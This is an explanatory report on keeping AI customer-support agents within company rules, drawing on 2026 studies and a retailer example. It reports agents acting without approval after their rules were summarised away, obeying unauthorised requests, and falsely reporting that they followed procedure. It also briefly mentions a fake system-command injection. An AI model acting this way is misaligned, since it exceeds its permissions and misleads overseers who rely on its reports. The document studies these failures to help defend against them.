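In the cases above, the rule was still in the context, but in a long session it may not be. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around an agent often replaces the older part of a session with a summary, a process called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. The summary can easily leave out a rule that has not mattered for 20 messages.

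Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. In wider tests with several models and summary methods, only 17% of such rules survived on average.

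Losses in ordinary use may be smaller. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had set in 44 real coding sessions, and about 81% survived the next summary. Part of the difference is probably that the 81% includes descriptions of what to build, which obviously belong in a summary. Instructions about how to work and what not to do were dropped about six times as often as those descriptions.

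Whether an agent keeps following a rule depends heavily on where the rule is stored. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, one of which banned purchases above $100. No model broke a rule while the full text was in view, but after the text was compacted into a summary, models broke rules in 30% of cases. In follow-up tests with three models, the rate didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions and which the software didn't summarize. It rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

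Chen also found that rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each figure comes from only 15 cases, but the gap is large.

The retailer's 30-day rule is in the agent's standing instructions, so it should persist as long as the software keeps those instructions unchanged. A temporary instruction is easier to lose. If an employee tells the agent in the middle of a case not to refund a lost parcel until the courier replies, that instruction exists only in the conversation. If the conversation is then summarized and the summary omits the instruction, the agent may issue the refund before the courier replies.

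### Long company handbooks

The tests so far used a handful of rules, but many companies have hundreds. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The agent received a short request, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and had to find and apply the relevant rules using email, chat, calendars and files. Software then checked an average of 12.7 conditions per task. More than a quarter of these checks were for forbidden actions.

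An attempt passed only if it met every condition. In the July 2026 ranking of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 came first with 36.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 23.5%. Stronger models have appeared since. The low scores partly reflect the strict marking. An agent that met each of 12.7 conditions 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 35% of tasks (0.92^12.7 ≈ 0.35). Allowing one missed condition raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the missed condition was often an approval or a limit, which an operator can't treat as minor.

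When the researchers read the failed attempts, they found that most followed one of four patterns.

| Failure pattern | Case in the tests | Possible equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys a request that the rules forbid | Only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was neither of them ordered one, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial the researchers examined. | A warehouse manager emails to approve a $140 refund, and the agent pays it |
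| The agent makes the required check, then acts against the result | A $7,500 item needed a manager's approval. Claude Opus 4.8 found that the junior analyst who spent the money had approved it, mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item. | The agent finds the purchase date, miscounts 34 days as 24 and pays |
| The agent skips the check and assumes it would pass | Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a request to an insurer without opening the patient's lab report, which was one day too old | The agent refunds a return without opening the order |
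| The agent reports that it followed the rules when it did not | The same Gemini agent said it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure" | The case note describes a late refund as "within policy" |

Higher reasoning settings improved some models' scores, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's. In the dismissal case, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

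Panavas and colleagues conclude that an agent's own report is the least reliable part of its record. In nearly every failed attempt, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. The retailer should check refunds against the order database and the payment system, and never count "within policy" in a case note as evidence. Arike and colleagues had found that agents' descriptions of their goals matched their measured drift, but those agents were describing a general aim, and an agent can do that accurately while still being wrong about a specific action, such as whether it opened a file.

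The researchers attribute the failures to the handbook having less influence as a task goes on. They did not test this separately, for example by giving the agent the same task with only the relevant page, so it might have made some of the same mistakes at the start. The retailer's rules fit on a single page, so 36.2% is not an estimate of how often its agent would succeed.

### When drift levels off

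Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift soon settled around a steady level, rather than increasing throughout the conversation as it did in some other experiments. In one test, small open models rewrote a passage over eight turns while new requests conflicted more and more with the original instructions. In another, the models played customers with a fixed goal talking to a retail or airline agent.

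At each turn t, the researchers compared the probabilities q_t that the model gave to possible next tokens with the probabilities p_t from GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) · log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and larger if they differ more. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

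D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above D* = −a/b and rise when it is below. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so D* was about 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards D*.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, that divergence stayed within bounds in short conversations. With these values, the equation becomes D_{t+1} = 15.5 − 0.05 · D_t, so the divergence in one turn barely predicts the divergence in the next. Random variation around a fixed average would give the same result without any restoring force.

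This can be true while an agent increasingly breaks a particular rule. The divergence covers all of a model's wording, so one wrong refund may hardly affect it. The conversations were also short, whereas Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban was still falling between turns 16 and 25. And a stable level can be bad, as when GPT-5 mini's violations of the speed rule reached 100% and could rise no further.

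Differences in pressure may also explain some of the disagreement. An agent that keeps reading new arguments or examples of bad behaviour is under more pressure to drift than one in a routine conversation. But pressure can't explain everything, because the conflicting requests in the rewriting task also grew stronger with each turn. Researchers could settle the matter by running the same agents for 30 turns or more, with and without pressure, and recording both the divergence and every broken rule. If violations rose while the divergence stayed flat, the choice of measure would explain much of the disagreement.

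### Remedies during a session

The easiest remedy is to state the rules clearly and repeat them. In the investment test, telling the agent which competing aim to ignore helped. GPT-5 mini also recovered from inherited drift far more consistently when its instructions made clear that existing holdings counted towards the budget. The retailer could replace "Refunds only within 30 days" with "Decline refunds after day 30, even if the customer gives a sympathetic reason, and offer a handover."

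The evidence for repetition is encouraging but uneven:

- Dongre and colleagues repeated the goal to their simulated customers at turns 4 and 7, and average divergence fell by 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated steady level for Llama 3.1 8B but slightly raised it for the 70B version.
- Wang and colleagues restated the instruction to wait after compaction, which cut the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 in 100 to 13.
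- Chen had the software put the exact rules back after each compaction, and violations fell from 30% to zero. The rules took up about 47 tokens.
- Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance falls too far, and states that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it.

The summary may have caused the 13 remaining failures. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary misstated the agent's task as making deletions rather than suggesting them, so a reminder to wait would have conflicted with the summary. The retailer should have its software insert the current rules word for word, and should also check the instructions in the summary.

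Shorter sessions give drift less time to develop. Gamage proposes ending a session at the turn where compliance with a prohibition falls to 50%, which for the bullet-point ban was about turn 11 in Mistral and turn 7 in Qwen. That is far too late for a rule about money, because the agent would already be breaking it half the time. The retailer should choose a much lower failure rate and test its own agent to find how long a session can run before reaching it. It would work better to set this limit in tokens than in messages, since a single tool result can be longer than the rest of the conversation.

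Summarising earlier can also help. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues used, summaries kept about 90% of the rules when they covered 10,000 tokens, and fewer as the text grew towards 100,000. Very short summaries are risky. When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept fell from 88% to 23%.

A fresh start removes the earlier behaviour that an agent might copy. The best evidence for it is the investment test by Arike and colleagues, in which drift stopped rising with the length of the temporary phase when they emptied the history. They applied no outside pressure, so the test doesn't show that a fresh agent would resist a customer who keeps pleading. The agent in the test also kept its holdings, and the retailer's agent likewise has to keep the facts of the case. If a new session has no record of the $70 already refunded, the agent may refund it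 again.

The retailer could build the new session from a checked summary:

1. Software copies the order number, purchase date and refunds already paid from the company's databases.
2. The model summarises what the customer wants and lists any promises made to them.
3. A separate step copies temporary instructions from staff word for word, such as waiting for the courier.
4. Software adds the current rules from the scope record and leaves out the agent's opinions, such as "this customer deserves an exception".

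Wang and colleagues tested something close to the third step. They had a separate program extract the user's rules and attach them to the summary, which raised the share of rules that survived to over 90%. The model then complied in 93% to 96% of the test questions. Extraction can still miss a rule, so a person should check the summary when the case involves money. If 300 conversations a week need a one-minute check, staff would spend five hours a week on them.

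Fixed checks outside the model should enforce any prohibition that software can express, as Panavas and colleagues also recommend. The retailer's check on refund amounts and dates works the same way on the fortieth message as on the first, however persuasive the customer has been. The confirmation template can enforce the ban on announcing a refund too early, if the software blocks the agent from writing its own confirmations.

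Some rules need too much judgement for this, such as not pressuring a customer to withdraw a complaint. A second model could watch for such behaviour during the conversation, since a review at the end may come after the agent has already caused harm. But *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an earlier supervisor of this kind targeted easily fixed problems, such as errors and repeated actions. Gradual drift is harder to catch, so the retailer should still repeat these rules and keep sessions short.

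## Updating an agent when company rules change

If a company changes a rule and nobody updates the agent, the agent goes wrong by following its instructions exactly. The retailer's new 14-day return window for electronics is an example. The head of returns approves it on 1 May 2026, to take effect on 1 June, and all other goods keep the 30-day window. The retailer can make the change in six steps:

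1. Find every copy of the old rule.
2. Settle which source has authority, and from what date.
3. Edit the rule.
4. Remove the stale copies.
5. Test affected and protected tasks.
6. Release the new version.

Staff who start with the edit tend to stop at the copies they already know about.

### Finding the old rule

The 30-day window appears in the agent's instructions, the refund check, several help articles, the template for refusal emails and the launch tests. A text search for "30 days" finds most of these but misses an article that says "a month" and a line of code that compares a number with 30.

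The agent's stored notes are harder to search. A note that reads "headphones, day 22, refunded, customer happy" preserves the old rule without stating it. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites evidence that agents with records of past tasks tend to repeat the recorded output when a new request looks similar. The retailer should therefore search the notes by product and outcome as well as by wording. It can also ask the agent about a return on day 20 and check the log for the articles and notes the agent opened, which may reveal copies of the old rule that nobody thought of.

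The search will probably find contradictions. For example, the start date might be "next week" in a chat message, 1 July in a draft article and 1 June in the signed decision. The scope record lists the head of returns, who signed the decision, as the owner of the time rule, so the 1 June date applies.

### Orders placed before the change

Suppose a customer buys $60 headphones on 25 May and asks to return them on 12 June, 18 days later. The agent should refund the customer under the rule in force at purchase but decline under the rule in force at the return, and "from 1 June" doesn't specify which rule applies.

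Lawyers face the same question whenever a statute changes. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that applies generally depends on when the relevant events happened, so an earlier law can govern a dispute that arises after an amendment. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) separates the date a rule takes effect from the facts it may govern. The retailer has to record both. It decides that the purchase date governs, because the customer bought the headphones when the shop was promising 30 days, and the agent pays the refund.

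The old rule therefore remains valid for some customers until 30 June, which is day 30 for an order placed on 31 May. To handle the overlap, the retailer can keep what *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) calls a version store, which holds every past version of a rule with the dates from which it applied. For return windows, a short table is enough:

| Products | Order placed | Return window |
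|---|---|---|
| Electronics | Up to 31 May 2026 | 30 days |
| Electronics | From 1 June 2026 | 14 days |
| All other goods | Any date | 30 days |

Software can check such a table for mistakes. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes a system for contracts that allows no gaps or overlaps between versions of a clause, and lets only the latest version omit an end date. If someone entered 2 June as the start date for the new window, this check would reveal that electronics bought on 1 June had no rule.

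### Editing the rule and removing old copies

The refund check can now take the window from the table instead of using 30 days for everything. The $100 limit per order stays as it was. If w(c, p) is the window for product category c bought on date p, the number of days since purchase, d, must satisfy:

d ≤ w(c, p)

For the headphones bought on 25 May, w is 30 and d is 18, so the refund passes. If the customer had bought them on 1 June and returned them on 19 June, d would still be 18 but w would be 14, and the refund would fail.

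The order database can use the same table to show the agent the last return date for each item. The agent's instructions can then say "refund only up to the return date shown in the order" instead of giving a number of days. That removes one copy of the rule, so the instructions won't need editing the next time a return window changes.

The retailer also has to check that the rule's wording matches its intent. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a company that meant to compensate every customer affected by a delay, but accidentally made compensation depend on the customer requesting changes. An agent that followed the policy literally would refuse a customer who only reported the delay. The retailer could make a similar mistake by writing "customers who want to exchange electronics have 14 days", which doesn't cover refunds. It should also define electronics by the product category in its database,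 so that the agent doesn't have to decide whether a phone case counts.

The old help article is now correct only for earlier orders, so the retailer should replace it with one article that gives both windows and their dates. Staff can delete the drafts and the notes on past headphone refunds. They can move the old article to an archive the agent can't search, in case they later need it to explain why the agent paid a particular refund.

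### Testing and releasing the change

The tests should concentrate on the places where one rule gives way to another:

| Test case | Correct result | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones bought on 1 June, returned on day 14 | Refund | Protected |
| The same headphones, returned on day 15 | Decline and offer a person | Affected |
| Headphones bought on 31 May, returned on day 20 | Refund | Protected |
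| Headphones bought on 31 May, returned on day 31 | Decline and offer a person | Protected |
| Coat bought on 1 June, returned on day 20 | Refund | Protected |
| Coat and headphones in one $90 order from 1 June, both returned on day 20 | Refund the coat only | Affected |
| Customer gives 31 May as the purchase date, database shows 2 June, returned on day 20 | Decline and offer a person | Affected |

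The retailer can also run past cases through the old and new rules and compare the decisions. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) calls this a "decision diff", which lists the cases a new policy would newly allow, deny or send for review. Suppose 300 of last week's 1,500 refunds were for electronics, and 90 of those came after day 14. With the original dates, all 1,500 decisions should stay the same, because every customer ordered before June. If staff move the dates forward so that every purchase falls in June, the comparison should show exactly 90 new refusals, and any other difference is a fault.

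*VeriWeave Govern* also describes introducing a rule in shadow mode, where the software records what the rule would decide without acting on it. For the electronics rule, the retailer has an even easier option, which is to release it on 28 May, before any order qualifies for the shorter window, and confirm that nothing changes. The first return the rule can affect is one made on day 15, which falls on 16 June, so two weeks without problems after 1 June would not show that it works. Staff should watch refusals most closely in the second half of June.

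The retailer should keep the table of windows separate from the rest of the agent's version. Otherwise, rolling the agent back because of an unrelated fault will also restore the 30-day window for everyone.

### A test across six policy stages

Companies increasingly have AI build and maintain their agents. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when company rules change. A coding agent, called the builder, read a company's documents, team chats and software instructions, and built a customer support agent from them. It then updated that agent five times as the company's policies changed. At each update, some documents were new and others had been edited or archived, but the builder received no list of these changes.

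Seven models built the agents. One fictional company, a technology provider called Redwood Inference, started with 26 documents, and an airline called Skyway Air started with more than 10,000. In a third set of tests, the documents were damaged in controlled ways. The finished agents handled 668 support tickets from simulated customers, in 15,571 conversations. The customers behaved in 14 different ways, such as switching to a different request or asking the agent to skip a required step.

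Software scored every ticket by comparing the final state of the company's records with the correct state and checking for required and forbidden actions. A ticket passed only if every condition held. A separate model looked for the cause of each failure but did not affect the score.

In most failures, the agent already had the rule it needed. At the airline, about a third of failures came from missing rules, a third from facts the agent never asked the customer for, and a third from mistakes in applying the rules. An operator therefore can't confirm that an update works just by checking that the new text is in place.

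Some builders made mistakes that a human team could also make. Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for changes by filtering documents by modification date, missed the newly added files, and did much worse at that stage. Later, the company limited how much text an agent could send to its model at once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 ran regression tests without this limit, and their agents then failed when they exceeded it. Sonnet 5.5 tested with the limit in place, and its agent resolved nearly every ticket.

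**Old versions of the rules.** A few old versions did little harm. On one hotel refund ticket, agents that held three or four of them passed all 14 attempts. But among airline tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the pass rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three once six or more old versions had accumulated. This is a correlation, and may partly reflect that rules that change often are harder to apply. The drop is still a good reason for the retailer to remove old versions at every update.

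**Missing rules.** Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the builders' scores by a median of 15 percentage points, the largest drop from any kind of damage. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the field alone or handed the ticket over, but agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They assigned each one to a team that appeared only in a retired note and told the customer it had gone there. If the retailer deleted its old article on electronics before publishing the new one, its agent might fill the gap the same way, so both changes belong in one release.

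**Customers who correct themselves.** Some customers gave a wrong booking, date or amount and corrected it in their next message. With these customers, the agents' pass rate was less than half the 66% they achieved with plain, cooperative customers. Each ticket was paired with only one customer behaviour, so harder tickets may explain part of the drop. Agents often paid or changed something after the first message and didn't reverse it after the second. The retailer's agent should confirm the order and the item before it pays.

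No agent paid when a customer's message contained a fake system command to issue a $500 credit, even in the 27 runs where the builder had left out the rule against such commands. But when ineligible customers simply asked agents to waive a cancellation rule or make an exception for family, about nine in ten made payments they shouldn't have, even when the agent had been given the rule. Most of the few that refused came from builds with a step-by-step checklist of conditions. When the retailer's new 14-day rule starts, many customers who are used to 30 days will make similar requests, so the refund check needs the new window before then.

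Devanathan and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so small differences between builders may be due to chance. Every support agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have since appeared. All four authors work at companies in the industry, Observe.AI and New Measure, though they have released their data for others to check. At the airline, they barred builders from comparing the documents with earlier copies, which made the job harder than it would be for a retailer that keeps a record of its changes.

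### Looking rules up or compiling them

An agent can search the company's documents whenever it needs a rule, or its builder can compile the rules in advance into short notes or instructions. Devanathan and colleagues compared six designs at the airline. The table shows the percentage of tickets each design passed, grouped by whether the rule behind the ticket was new, unchanged or changed since the previous stage.

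| How the agent got its rules | New | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled into a network of linked facts | 59% | 53% | 55% |
| Compiled into notes, read with file commands | 57% | 56% | 51% |
| Compiled into instructions and workflows, no searching | 57% | 54% | 51% |
| Original documents, read with file commands | 56% | 52% | 45% |
| Compiled into notes, found through a search index | 49% | 45% | 46% |
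| Original documents, found through a search index | 47% | 41% | 34% |

Agents using the original documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones, while agents using compiled rules did only 3 to 7 points worse. The tickets for changed and new rules were different and may not be equally hard, but all six designs faced the same tickets, so the gap can be compared across designs. Compiling probably narrows the gap because it overwrites the old rule, which the original documents keep beside the new one. Even the best design failed 45% of the tickets on changed rules.

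Agents that opened files with simple commands also scored 9 to 10 points higher than agents that used a search index on the same material. An index returns isolated passages, while an agent that opens the file can see its headings and whether someone has marked it "draft" or "archived".

If the builder misreads a rule when compiling, every conversation gets the wrong version until the next update. Devanathan and colleagues gave their builders a checklist to run after each change, to find notes that still stated an old value, contradicted another note or were missing from the index. Compiling also takes longer than editing a document, but agents with compiled notes cost less than half as much per ticket as those with the original documents. The saving covered the extra building cost after about 80 tickets, which the retailer's agent handles in less than two hours.

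A third option is to give the agent the relevant instructions at each step of a task. *Beyond IVR* (2026), which shares an author with *Context2Agent Bench*, found that a support agent guided through a workflow this way was more reliable than one with a single fixed prompt.

The retailer can combine these methods. Its rules fit on one page, so it can write the ones that need judgement into the agent's instructions. Software should look up dates and amounts in the table each time the agent proposes a refund. This lookup avoids most of the risk of a document search because it selects one row by category and purchase date instead of choosing between similar passages.

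### Rules that differ by product, region or date

Two rules that seem to conflict may both be correct. Suppose the retailer keeps the 30-day window for electronics delivered to Canada. If an agent finds the Canadian article while helping a customer in another country, it will apply a current, approved rule to the wrong order.

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agents had access to 789 documents, including current and historical rules for different products, regions and periods. An expired insurance policy, for example, might still cover an incident that happened while it was in force. To succeed, an agent had to reach the customer's goal, meet the company's requirements throughout and leave protected records alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol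 succeeded on all three attempts for only 40% of the tasks.

Searching by topic often led to the wrong rule. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash searched for guidance on matching tax payments to periods, and the first result contained the right terms but was for another product. On average, the model opened 20 documents per task, compared with about five in the reference solutions.

Finding the right document was only part of the problem. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the applicable documents raised its success rate from 43.3% to 50.0%, while instead giving it everything the customer knew at the start raised the rate to 70.0%. The tasks also involved deadlines, approvals and limited funds, so the scores don't measure rule selection alone. But they suggest that an agent needs the facts of the case at least as much as the rule.

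The retailer's return windows depend on the product category, delivery country and purchase date, all of which are in the order database. The retailer should add a country column to its table and label each help article with the products, countries and dates it covers. Software can then remove articles that don't apply before the agent searches.

Zhao and colleagues also found runs in which the agent broke a rule but still reached the correct result. In four of them, the agent let an account fall below its required reserve and later restored the balance. In its tests, the retailer should check the log as well as the final result, since an agent that pays a wrong refund and then reverses it leaves the order looking correct.

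### Rule changes during a task

Because the purchase date determines the return window, the window can't change halfway through a conversation. Other rules take effect immediately. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a model of headphones at 14:00, and the retailer tells its agent to hand over every case involving that model. A customer wrote at 13:50 asking to return a pair, and the agent has already planned the refund.

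Agents often keep acting on what they learned before a change. In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), agents received 28 tools with meaningless names and had to find out by experiment what each one did. Each session had five tasks, and between tasks the software reassigned the names of seven tools. A call was stale if it used a name for its former purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 made an average of 2.33 stale calls per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.75 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93. Sonnet 5 still finished every session, but needed 194 actions on average instead of 116. A weaker model, Qwen 3.6 27B, made 3.67 stale calls per task. In one case it kept calling a reassigned search tool, changing only the search terms, although the tool returned nothing.

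The agents also overlooked a shortcut. Each tool's output showed which tool had run, so an agent that reached the wrong one could look up that tool's former name, call that name next, and repeat until it reached the tool it wanted. This would have taken about four extra actions per task on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 and Sonnet 5 about 32.

A written memory usually helped. It cut Qwen's stale calls to 2.05 per task but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76, possibly because the model failed to remove outdated entries. The changes in the test came between tasks, so it doesn't show how an agent reacts to a change during a task. Wrong calls in the test were also harmless because the tools only retrieved information, whereas a wrong call at the retailer can send money.

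*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) tested how agents respond when a rule changes while they are working. The agent had to infer a hidden rule for choosing among four actions, for example in a finance or healthcare scenario, and could try out cases of its own. The rule then changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering and another took its place, while a third began to have the opposite effect. Among the six models that had learned anything useful, accuracy immediately fell by an average of 26.9 points. By the end, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. Requiring the agents to try more cases didn't help.

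In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, agents described the rule the same way before and after the change. This figure measures the agents' descriptions of the rule, not their decisions. The podcast episode *Mitigating Autonomous Agent Policy Inertia Through Centralized Rule-Drift Verification* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026) reports that agents repeated outdated decisions in over a third of cases, which appears to be a misreading of this figure. The agents had no written policy to consult, so the result is more relevant to a case like a redefined date field than to a recall the retailer has announced.

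Even announcing the change may not be enough. When experimenters rewrote an agent's instructions partway through the investment test, some models kept to the old goal. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a related problem in which an agent has the new requirement but acts on a plan made under the old one. This happened in 15 of 30 simulated workflows that had no check on the plan.

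Their remedy is to store with each plan the exact version of every requirement behind it. Just before an important action, software compares those versions with the current ones. The action can proceed only if:

v_plan(k) = v_now(k) for every requirement k that the action depends on

If any version differs, the agent gets one chance to make a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the software blocks the action. In another 30 workflows, where one requirement changed after planning, this method produced the right result every time. An agent that refreshed its information only after choosing its action was wrong every time, as one would expect.

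When the information was refreshed earlier, the agent chose the right action in 28 of 30 workflows, but none succeeded because a second agent reviewed its work using outdated information and undid the correction. The retailer must therefore give a new rule to every model involved in a case, including any that reviews refunds. The study used one family of models and mostly a single revision per workflow, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often the method would work in a real company.

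For the recall, the retailer could number each version of its list of restricted products. The refund planned at 13:50 is labeled with version 7, and version 8 replaces it at 14:00. The payment system detects the mismatch and returns the case to the agent, which reads the new list and hands the customer over. For return windows, the software should compare the plan with the row that applies to the purchase date. Otherwise it would reject valid refunds on orders from May.

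The comparison should be part of the payment itself, because a rule can also change between the check and the action, as happened once in experiments by Chen, Wang and Brinton. If the agent promised the customer a refund before 14:00, the handover should include that promise so that the employee can decide whether to honour it.

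## Handling customer requests the agent was not built for

Customers haven't read the agent's scope record, so some of their requests will fall outside it even if the rules don't change.

### How demand moves

New products are the most visible source of requests the agent was not built for. The refurbished phones brought in warranty claims, which need skills the agent has never shown, such as finding out whether a screen failed or the customer dropped the phone. Other requests need authority the agent doesn't have. For example, a customer whose kettle arrived dented may offer to keep it in exchange for a $15 refund. The payment system would accept this refund because it is under $100 and within 30 days, but the scope record permits refunds only for returns.

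Customers also bring habits from general assistants. *AI agents rewrite customer experience playbook* (Carew, 2026) reports that Luke Duffell of the software company NiCE argued at a conference that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had set the standard for companies' own service. Someone used to those tools may ask the retailer's agent which headphones suit a small child. *Q&A* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of consumers now use AI to help with customer service queries, and that this changes how they challenge companies. Duffell and the person Sandle interviewed both work for companies that sell service software, so they have a commercial interest in the trend.

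*Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?* (Wilson, 2026) describes people having personal AI agents make purchases and contact companies for them. Such an agent could keep rewording a request for the same exception indefinitely.

### Answer, ask, refuse or hand over

With an unfamiliar request, the retailer's agent has four choices, and each can be a mistake.

| Choice | When it is right | What a mistake costs |
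|---|---|---|
| Answer | The task is permitted and the facts are clear | A wrong payment, or a promise the shop must honour or break |
| Ask | One more fact would settle which rule applies | The customer's time and patience |
| Refuse | The rules forbid the request for everyone | A customer goes without something the shop owed them |
| Hand over | Only staff may decide, or the case is still unclear | Staff time, and a wait for a customer the agent could have helped |

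A single message may need two kinds of handling. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tests chatbots on requests where company rules allow one part of an answer and forbid another. If a customer asks where a parcel is and also wants a gift card refunded, the agent should answer the parcel question and hand over the refund request.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer $60 and a handover costs $6. If p is the probability that the agent's decision is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) · 60. Handing over is cheaper when:

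(1 − p) · 60 > 6, which means p < 0.9

The agent should therefore hand over once its chance of error exceeds 10%. At a 20% chance of error, acting costs $12 on average, twice as much as a handover. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) give the general rule. If a handover costs c_l and an error costs c_w, the agent should hand over when p, its chance of being right, is below 1 − c_l/c_w. They prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the estimates of p are accurate.

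For an item worth $20, the threshold falls to 70%, so using one threshold for every request would waste staff time on cheap items. The rule also holds only if staff never make mistakes. If they get 3% of the $60 cases wrong, a handover costs 6 + 0.03 · 60 = $7.80, and the agent should act whenever its chance of error is below 13%.

Asking the customer a question is often cheaper than either. Asking "Has the phone developed a fault, or have you changed your mind?" might cost the equivalent of 50 cents in lost patience and cut the chance of error from 20% to 4%. The expected cost is then 0.50 + 0.04 · 60 = $2.90. The agent can also ask staff. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer with two active orders who mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks an employee to pick from a list of options and then finishes the case itself. If nobody answers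 in time, it uses a preset default, which for the retailer should never be a payment.

Agents can be fairly good at handling requests they were not built for. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers before routing them. In testing, more than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the handovers it should have.

### Who pays for a wrong statement

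An agent can also cause a loss by misstating a rule. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within that period, but the airline refused to give the reduced rate.

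In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. Having the correct information elsewhere on the site didn't help Air Canada either, because customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

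The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also never produced the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether better evidence of those terms would have protected the airline. Still, an operator would be unwise to assume that someone else will bear the loss.

This makes a wrong refusal more expensive for the retailer than it looks. Suppose the agent tells 300 customers a week that it is too late to do anything about a broken phone. If one in ten later proves a $200 warranty claim, the retailer owes $6,000 for each week of refusals and has also spent time arguing. It may also lose customers who never contacted the agent. CMSWire reports that when the support agent for Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, the story spread among developers and subscribers cancelled.

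### Why a model's confidence is a weak guide

The handover rule needs a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to prompt the model for a confidence estimate. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. In some runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate predictions were for that type of case. They compared runs with and without this figure to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The model was overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

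On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy (80%) was close to the true figure (78%), but the estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan case and 27 points too high for one type of online comment. GPT-5-mini also accepted more risk than the smaller GPT-5-nano. It switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, and GPT-5-nano switched at 91%. If the retailer replaced one model with the other, the number of handovers could change sharply under the same instructions.

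An agent that overestimates p, its chance of being right, by eight percentage points will act on cases where p is actually 82%. Acting on one of these cases costs $10.80 on average, compared with $6 for a handover.

Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation helped most when the model also reasoned before deciding. When errors counted four times as much as escalations, doing both raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B reached almost 100% after further training on worked examples, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it scored about 84%. A model can easily learn the arithmetic, so the operator's main job is to supply a reliable accuracy estimate.

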